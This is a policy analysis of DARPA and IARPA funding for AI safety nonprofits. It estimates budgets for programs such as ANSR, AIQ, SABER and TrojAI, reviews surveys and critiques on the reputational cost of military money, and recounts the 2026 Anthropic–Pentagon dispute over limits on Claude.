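In 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing programs, which Forecast International describes as complete. Spread evenly over five years, that would be about $400 million a year, somewhat more than DARPA reported for AI research in 2024 or 2025. The figures may not cover the same kinds of work, but they don't show DARPA's AI budget growing along with the AI industry.

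### One assurance program, year by year

DARPA's justification book, the detailed document behind its budget request, gives yearly sums for some individual programs. Forecast International took the following figures from it for ANSR, the program that combines neural networks with logical rules:

| Fiscal year | ANSR budget |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.6 million |
| 2024 | $14 million |
| 2025 | $19 million |
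| 2026 (request) | $4 million |

ANSR's total is $46.6 million over four years, shared among all the organizations in the program. In its biggest year, it accounted for only about 6 percent of DARPA's AI research. If DARPA runs three to five assurance programs at once, each as large as ANSR in its biggest year, it spends roughly $60 million to $95 million a year on them. This is a guess based on one program, but the true figure is probably far below DARPA's total budget.

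ANSR's budget doubled in two years and then fell by 79 percent. Forecast International attributes the fall to the move between budget lines and, probably, to the program nearing its end. A small nonprofit that used ANSR money to hire three researchers in 2025 would have needed other funding for them within about a year.

### What outsiders can infer about IARPA

The government publishes a total for the national intelligence budget each year but does not break it down by agency. It usually argues that foreign intelligence services could learn about an agency's priorities from changes in its spending. Congress sets out the details in classified documents. The explanatory statement for the 2026 defense spending act, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, refers to budget items in "related classified annexes". The Pentagon's budget tables list $37 billion for classified research programs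 in 2026 as a single sum, and nobody outside the government can tell whether any of it is IARPA's.

Individual IARPA awards are easier to find because most IARPA research is unclassified. But a search of public spending records for "IARPA" may miss awards listed under the agencies that handled its competitions, such as the Army for TrojAI and the Interior Department for the Accelerator.

TrojAI's call for proposals also allows a rough estimate of the program's cost. If the equivalent of two full-time senior researchers cost $300,000 each a year, including overhead, and the 16 to 20 students and postdocs cost $100,000 each, the research teams would have cost about $2.4 million a year, or $12 million over nearly five years. The program's total cost could easily be twice that, since companies usually charge more than universities and IARPA also had to pay for four testing partners and more than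 19,000 models. Divided among the four main teams, $2.4 million a year is $600,000 each, close to what SRI may be getting from AIQ.

### What a single award is worth

SRI's AIQ award is for $1,768,725. If that covers both of AIQ's 18-month phases, it comes to about $590,000 a year, enough to pay two researchers at $295,000 each, including overhead. If it covers only the first phase, it comes to $1.18 million a year, enough to pay four.

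Kitware's $3.7 million contract to run AIQ's large-scale tests is worth about $1.2 million a year if it runs 36 months, or about $2.5 million a year if it runs 18. The known SABER awards are about $3.9 million, $4 million and $4.7 million. SABER lasts two years, so each award pays roughly $2 million to $2.4 million a year, some of which has to cover secure facilities and week-long field tests.

These five awards add up to about $18 million. SRI is the only nonprofit among the publicly known recipients, and its award is the smallest, at about a tenth of the total. Five awards are too few to show that DARPA pays nonprofits less, and running a large test system or taking equipment into the field costs more than proving theorems.

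A subaward is usually smaller. If a nonprofit did a fifth of the work on a $4 million SABER project, it would get $800,000, or $400,000 a year for two years. A fifth of Kitware's AIQ contract, spread over three years, would be just under $250,000 a year, enough for one researcher at most. AI Forge caps a whole university project at $1.5 million, and AICRAFT paid each researcher $1,000.

A bigger request also won't necessarily bring a bigger award. DARPA required AIQ proposers to justify their labor, materials and travel in detail. It also said that offering to share the cost could count in a proposer's favor if the work had commercial prospects. A company can treat its share as an investment in a future product, but a nonprofit would have to ask its donors to cover it, and some would refuse to subsidize the Pentagon.

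### From $4.8 billion to a safety nonprofit

The table narrows DARPA's budget step by step. The years differ because no single source covers every step.

| Step | Best available figure |
|---|---|
| All of DARPA | $4.79 billion (2026) |
| AI research | $324 million (2025 estimate) |
| AI assurance research | No official total; perhaps $60 million to $95 million a year, judging by ANSR |
| Assurance research that nonprofits can apply for | No official total; less than the line above |
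| Won by nonprofits other than universities | No figure for AI; 4 percent of all DARPA research spending in 2020 |
| Won by safety nonprofits | No figure |

Official data cover only the first two steps. The fourth step depends on what "open to nonprofits" means, because AIQ was fully open to them, but almost no safety nonprofit could lead a project under SABER or AI Forge.

Nonprofits other than universities won 4 percent of DARPA's research funding in 2020 (fifth row). If they win the same share of its funding for assurance research, they get roughly $2.4 million to $3.8 million a year. If they win that share of all its AI research funding, they get about $13 million. Either sum would be divided among all of them, including SRI and the other big institutes.

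This estimate could be too low. Institutes like SRI may win a larger share of DARPA's funding for AI than of its funding for aircraft and microelectronics, which is a large part of its budget and goes mainly to companies. The 4 percent also probably leaves out money that reached nonprofits through subawards from companies and universities, and it reflects past winners, few of which were safety nonprofits. DARPA has no quota, so one successful proposal from a safety nonprofit could bring in more than all such nonprofits won in earlier years.

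Even under generous assumptions, the sums are small. If half of DARPA's AI research funding went to assurance and nonprofits won three times their 2020 share, they would get about $19 million a year in total. One well-funded safety nonprofit could spend most of that.

### What federal award records can show

USAspending, the government's public database of contracts and grants, is searchable by recipient. It is the best way to check whether a particular safety nonprofit has won DARPA or IARPA money directly, but an empty result is not conclusive.

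A nonprofit may have received money even if a search of the award records for its name finds nothing. Its legal name may be different from its public one. Some small groups have no legal identity and receive money through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles it for them. The Pentagon's contract data appear about three months late. When a consortium holds the main agreement, the record may name only the consortium's manager. A subaward may also be too far down the chain of awards to appear at all, as with AI Forge.

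Other evidence suggests that such awards are rare. None of the five AIQ and SABER awards of known size seems to have gone to a safety nonprofit, and none of the performers who wrote TrojAI's final report listed one as an affiliation. Many safety nonprofits announce their main supporters and would have little reason to leave out a large government award unless they expected criticism for it.

### Compared with donors

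FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit founded in 2022, is a useful comparison because its research on robustness, deception and interpretability overlaps with what DARPA funds. It secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters, none of them a defense or intelligence agency, were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund backed by an association of leading AI companies.

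The announcement doesn't say how long the commitments to FAR.AI last. If they last three years, they provide $10 million a year, and SRI's award, spread over the same period, would add 6 percent. To replace these donors completely, FAR.AI would need about 17 awards the size of SRI's at the same time, or eight the size of Kitware's. It would have to write many more proposals than that, because most would probably fail.

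FAR.AI is one of the larger safety nonprofits, so its funding doesn't show what a typical group gets. Nobody keeps an official count of philanthropic spending on AI safety, and estimates vary because some include only technical research while others add policy work, training programs and grants to universities. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend roughly $40 million within five months on a single call for proposals in technical AI safety research. Some of FAR.AI's money may have come from that call, so adding the two figures could count some money twice. Either figure is several times what nonprofits other than universities plausibly win from DARPA for AI assurance in a year.

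Donors' money is also more flexible. FAR.AI plans to use its funding to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team, support at least 20 fellows a year, and hold more workshops. Of these, a DARPA research award would normally pay only for the researchers, and only for those working on the agreed project. A donor may also let a nonprofit drop a line of research that isn't working and try another, whereas DARPA usually requires the program manager's agreement first.

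An award like SRI's would be large for a small nonprofit. If a group had ten staff and an annual budget of $2 million, the award would provide about 30 percent of its income over three years, or almost 60 percent if the money came within 18 months. That is as much as many groups get from their largest donor. It would also make the group less dependent on any one foundation.

The time spent applying offsets some of this benefit. Suppose that a full proposal takes six weeks of staff time and one in ten succeeds. The nonprofit would then spend 60 weeks on proposals for each award it won. An award like SRI's pays for about six years of one researcher's time, so the proposals would take nearly a fifth as much time as the award funds. The success rate should be much higher than one in ten for a group whose work closely matches a program and whose abstract DARPA has already encouraged, and could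 be lower for a group that applies to every call with "AI" in the title.

Defense money could therefore replace a medium-sized donor to a small nonprofit for two or three years, but it is a poor replacement for a major donor. The nonprofit would still need donors to pay for writing proposals, for research outside the agreed project, and for salaries while it waited for the award. A group with an annual budget of $2 million would spend $1.5 million during a nine-month wait like SRI's.

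## What is known about the reputational cost of military money

Defense money is likely to be a modest and temporary part of a safety nonprofit's income, so even a small loss of goodwill could cancel out the benefit. People might decline to work for the nonprofit, outside researchers might decline to collaborate with it, donors might leave, and readers might stop trusting its findings. Surveys give some idea of the effect on hiring, but the evidence on the other three is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from disputes at companies that sell AI.

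### Hiring

The most detailed survey is more than six years old. Between March and May 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies to ask how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. Only 160 replied. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38 percent of respondents felt positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative. At that rate, a nonprofit with eight suitable candidates for a job might lose two, possibly including the best.

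The answers depended heavily on what the project was for. A majority said they would be more willing if the money was only for basic research, and even more said the same about a chance to provide a global benefit such as humanitarian relief. Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five invented contracts. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 18 were willing to work on it, compared with 8 of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets for American soldiers. The gap is large, though the groups are tiny. AIQ's mathematical work would probably put off far fewer applicants than SABER's attacks on drones.

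The survey's 4 percent response rate leaves plenty of room for bias. (A later CSET summary gives 164 replies and a rate of 1.4 percent.) An invitation that didn't mention defense drew replies at about the same rate, but the people who replied could still have had unusual opinions. The respondents also weren't typical recruits for a safety nonprofit, since 62 percent worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees. People who join a small charity to prevent a catastrophe may care more about where its money comes from.

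In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) got survey replies from 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, a group closer to a nonprofit's research staff. These researchers had little trust in the US military and strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses of AI. If their employer decided to work on such weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to. In a nonprofit with 12 staff, that would be about four people. Fewer would actually resign than say so in a survey, but a nonprofit that small would struggle to replace even two people.

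A 2021 survey by the research institute RAND, with replies from 1,178 software engineers, found a similar pattern. Most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. CSET points out that RAND asked how people felt about the uses, while its own survey asked whether they would do the work, which engineers may not want to do even if they accept the use.

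More recent polls are mostly of the general public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, whose unease centered on weapons that kill without human control. In a February poll of 1,976 American adults by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 49 percent supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and 21 percent favored deployment. These polls can't predict who will apply for a research job, but they also suggest that how research is used matters more to people than who funds it.

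The surveys of AI professionals all predate ChatGPT, the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the war in Gaza. The invasion may have made some researchers more willing to work on defense, and reports of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza may have had the opposite effect on others. A nonprofit would learn more from asking its own staff and its last ten applicants than from these surveys.

### Collaborators

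Some researchers reject military money whatever it pays for. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) urge their colleagues to avoid military funding and collaborations where they can. Both work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and presented the paper at a workshop on AI and peace at a major machine learning conference. They argue that AI researchers contribute to weapons and benefit from the military's interest in their field, even if they never harm anyone directly. They also object to military funding for basic research, because they think it normalizes the relationship between scientists and the military and helps knowledge and people move between them.

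A researcher who agreed with Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia might refuse to write a paper with a DARPA-funded nonprofit, even on a harmless subject. They make allowances for people with less power, such as early-career researchers and international students, and recommend civilian agencies and trustworthy foundations as alternatives. This advice is easier to follow for most safety nonprofits, which already rely on donations, than for many professors.

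Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has refused military funding for most of his long career and wrote an essay explaining why. By the time of the CSET survey, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who is now prominent in AI safety, had spoken out "very firmly against" military use of AI. Critics of military AI may still be willing to work with a nonprofit that takes Pentagon money.

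CSET's respondents did not seem to expect much trouble from colleagues. When Aiken and colleagues asked about the downsides of Pentagon work, "negative reactions from peers" was one of the less common answers. The most common was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work, and paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing were also more common than peer reactions. But about half of the respondents had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, where such work is normal. The argument over AICRAFT on LessWrong shows that at least some people who follow AI safety will object in public.

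Lost collaborations are also hard to count. A researcher who dislikes a nonprofit's funding may ignore its emails without the nonprofit ever finding out why.

### Donors

The little evidence available suggests that some donors tolerate contact with defense and intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy was the founding donor of CSET, whose first director had run IARPA. The AI Alignment Foundation says it engages with DARPA and still has several outside funders. But talking to officials or hiring a former one is different from accepting a military contract.

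The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned against autonomous weapons, supported a 2026 survey of national security experts. It was evidently willing to pay for work involving defense experts, but could still object if a group it funded developed attacks on military drones. A nonprofit that depends on two or three donors can ask each of them before applying for military money, to reduce the risk of losing one.

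Even donors with no ethical objection to military money could give less. If a nonprofit wins an award like SRI's, a foundation may decide that another group needs its money more. When the award ends, the foundation may already have committed its budget elsewhere.

### Does basic research draw scientists into war planning?

A reader might reasonably ask whether Pentagon money has influenced a nonprofit's choice of problems. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that it influences academic researchers. They collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals, published between late 2007 and late 2023, and used software to search them, sort them by topic and find calls that the Pentagon reissued regularly. They then read a selection closely.

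Widder and colleagues conclude that the "basic research" label makes it easier for scientists to avoid thinking about military uses, even as the calls draw them into the Pentagon's plans. A 2024 call for a faculty fellowship invites "blue sky" research but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs, and the fellowship also aims to train students "for the defense workforce". An Army call for research on laser-based sensing lists artillery targeting as a possible use. Widder and colleagues call this process "enlistment" and think it runs in both directions, since the Pentagon also shapes its calls around what scientists want to study.

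They also describe a recurring "one small problem" argument, in which a funding call praises the progress of a military technology, admits that a problem remains, and uses it to justify more research. This description fits both SABER and AI Forge's challenge on continual learning well, since neither funds work on whether the military should do without the technology.

The paper offers less evidence about what happens after researchers get the money. Widder and colleagues read funding calls, not awards or the resulting papers. They present their examples as indicative and don't count how many calls fit the pattern. A professor may write a paragraph about soldiers to win a grant and then do the same research as before. The variety of TrojAI's publications suggests that researchers can keep a good deal of freedom.

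A funder can change a field without mentioning war. Widder and colleagues cite earlier work by Gururaja and others, which found that the culture of natural language processing changed after the Pentagon moved from long-term support to competitions on shared tests. TrojAI's leaderboard may have had a similar influence, since its detectors often became too specialized for one round of tests. A safety nonprofit might therefore worry less about patriotic language in a call for proposals than about whether the program rewards quick gains on a narrow measure.

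Foundations also shape the research they pay for, so refusing Pentagon money doesn't by itself make a nonprofit independent. A nonprofit that takes the money can check whether it would have chosen the same question with foundation funding. If it would have chosen a different one, critics have a point that military money shaped its research.

### Is military use lowering the standard of safety?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, direct some of their criticism at safety organizations. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop the methods used to judge whether nuclear power was safe enough. Starr thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed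 an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

Governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have set their own standards instead, and justify them by citing an arms race with China and speculative risks of human extinction. They also say these groups have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from safety engineering and weakened their meaning, so that an AI system can appear to have passed the kind of examination that older military equipment must pass when it hasn't.

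In an earlier post, the AI Now Institute also says that the public cannot see how developers tested these systems, and that the developers have an obvious interest in the results. The institute found no evidence that military AI meets basic safety engineering standards, and it considers this a strong argument for a moratorium until someone provides such evidence.

The critics are right that the new research programs don't define how safe a system must be. AIQ has a target for predicting a model's performance but none for the performance itself, and SABER sets no level of robustness that a vehicle must reach before the Army can use it. The Department of War's stated tolerance for imperfect alignment is also close to what Khlaaf and Myers West fear.

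The critics are less convincing when they blame safety research for this. TrojAI's final report acknowledges that traditional detection methods don't work on large language models, and an official could use that finding to keep a model out of service. The thresholds the critics want would also be useless without reliable ways to tell whether a system meets them. The existing methods are poor for large language models, and AIQ's purpose is to improve them.

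Officials can make bad decisions even when the research method is sound. If a nonprofit reports that a system failed one test in ten, an official could ignore the result, or announce that an independent safety group had evaluated the system and leave out the failures. The nonprofit's main protection is the right to publish, which lets outsiders compare the announcement with the findings. SABER's rules would not have given the nonprofit that right.

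### The case for safety work in government

Supporters of defense funding, including AICRAFT's defenders, reply that the military needs AI it can rely on. Public money can also expand safety research without taking staff or computers from the AI companies' own safety teams. In the CSET survey, just under half of respondents to a question about benefits chose the ability to influence the Pentagon.

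There is some sign of demand among national security professionals. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a group that included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals answered 70 questions about AI. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and experts worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, so the result may not represent officials in general.

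Even if many officials feel this way, they may not control the budget or the schedule. The reply is also a reason for somebody to do the research, but not for a particular nonprofit to do it. It is strongest for a group with rare skills. If SRI or a university would do the work equally well, the nonprofit adds little by doing it, and even slight reputational damage would outweigh that contribution.

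Safety is hard to add to a finished system, as software companies learned with computer security. Researchers whom the government pays but keeps away from the people who build its systems may have little influence on those systems. A nonprofit that hopes to change the Pentagon from inside should ask who will read its results and whether those readers can delay or cancel anything.

### Project Maven and Google's staff

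The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 and gave Google an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". Several resigned. Google gave up the contract and said it would not support AI for weapons.

Even then, protest did not always work. Microsoft employees asked their company to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract the same year, but Microsoft kept bidding and won it in October 2019. By early 2026, Google had a Pentagon contract for unclassified work and was seeking clearance for more sensitive projects, according to WIRED's *AI Safety Meets the War Machine*, which describes technology companies as eager military contractors. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who admire the Maven campaign, say it slowed Google's move toward the military.

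Google could give up Maven at little financial cost, but a small nonprofit that relied on DARPA for much of its income would have to lay people off if it gave up that funding. Its staff would know this, so some of those who objected might keep quiet until they found another job.

### Anthropic and the limits on Claude

Anthropic already worked closely with the military when the 2026 dispute began. It was the first major AI company cleared for classified use and had a $200 million Pentagon contract. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

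Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

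Two courts have since reached different conclusions about two separate legal powers that the government used:

- On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and related measures. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation". The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to tell its contractors to cut unrelated business ties with the company, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.
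- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority thought the department had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform certain military tasks, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

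The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

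Anthropic's refusal did not turn the public against it. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) polled 1,541 registered voters in March and found that nearly half sided with the company rather than Hegseth. By early March, 691 Google employees and 96 OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting limits on military use, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*.

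Google's protesters in 2018 wanted their company out of the business of war. In 2026, employees at rival companies supported the position of a firm that sold AI to the military but refused two uses of it. These employees may have different private views, and the 2026 letter was only days old at the time of the count. Still, the argument seems to have moved from whether to work with the Pentagon to what the work is for, the distinction that mattered most in the older surveys.

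### A nonprofit with nothing to sell

A research nonprofit is unlikely to have a similar dispute. Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon wanted continuing access to a product the company controlled. If a nonprofit publishes a method for detecting trojans under a permissive license, the military can use it for any lawful purpose and has no reason to demand new terms. The nonprofit has no influence over how people use its work once it is public, so it has to set its ethical limits when it chooses the project.

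The dispute could still affect a nonprofit's daily work. Many safety researchers study Claude or write code with it, and a ban on using it for defense work might force them to switch to another model for a DARPA project. A nonprofit can ask the contracting officer whether the ban would cover a particular experiment before it writes its budget. A group funded by both Anthropic and the Pentagon should also expect both to question its loyalties.

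Criticizing the government is riskier. The California ruling offers some protection against official punishment for speech, but a court is unlikely to make DARPA fund a nonprofit's next proposal. Program managers have wide discretion, and a rejected group might never know whether its public statements affected the decision. A nonprofit that studies backdoors and publishes nothing about policy has little to fear, but one that also campaigns for limits on military AI could start to soften its reports without being asked, and its readers would have no way to tell.

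### Policies on defense funding

Nonprofits often publish a list of their main funders, as FAR.AI does, but such a list isn't a policy on military money. A nonprofit that lists no defense agency may have refused this funding on principle, applied for it unsuccessfully, or never considered it.

Carnegie Mellon University is also a nonprofit, and it gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon. According to Widder and colleagues, its written policy is that researchers must normally be free to publish what they do with the money, and restricted work mostly takes place in separate units. The university's computer science school has also discussed distinguishing weapons research from other military research, but it counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" work because the university had not put any weapons on the vehicle.

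A safety nonprofit could easily make the same mistake. If its policy only rules out building weapons, its staff may disagree about whether software that blinds an enemy drone is a weapon. A clearer policy would be to accept defense money only for unclassified research that the nonprofit is free to publish, and not to develop attacks for military use. TrojAI and AIQ would normally meet both conditions, while SABER would meet neither. People who object to the military as a funder would still be unhappy, but they would know the nonprofit's policy before joining or donating.

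The nonprofit should publish the policy before it applies for any funding, because a policy that first appears alongside the news of an award will look like an excuse.
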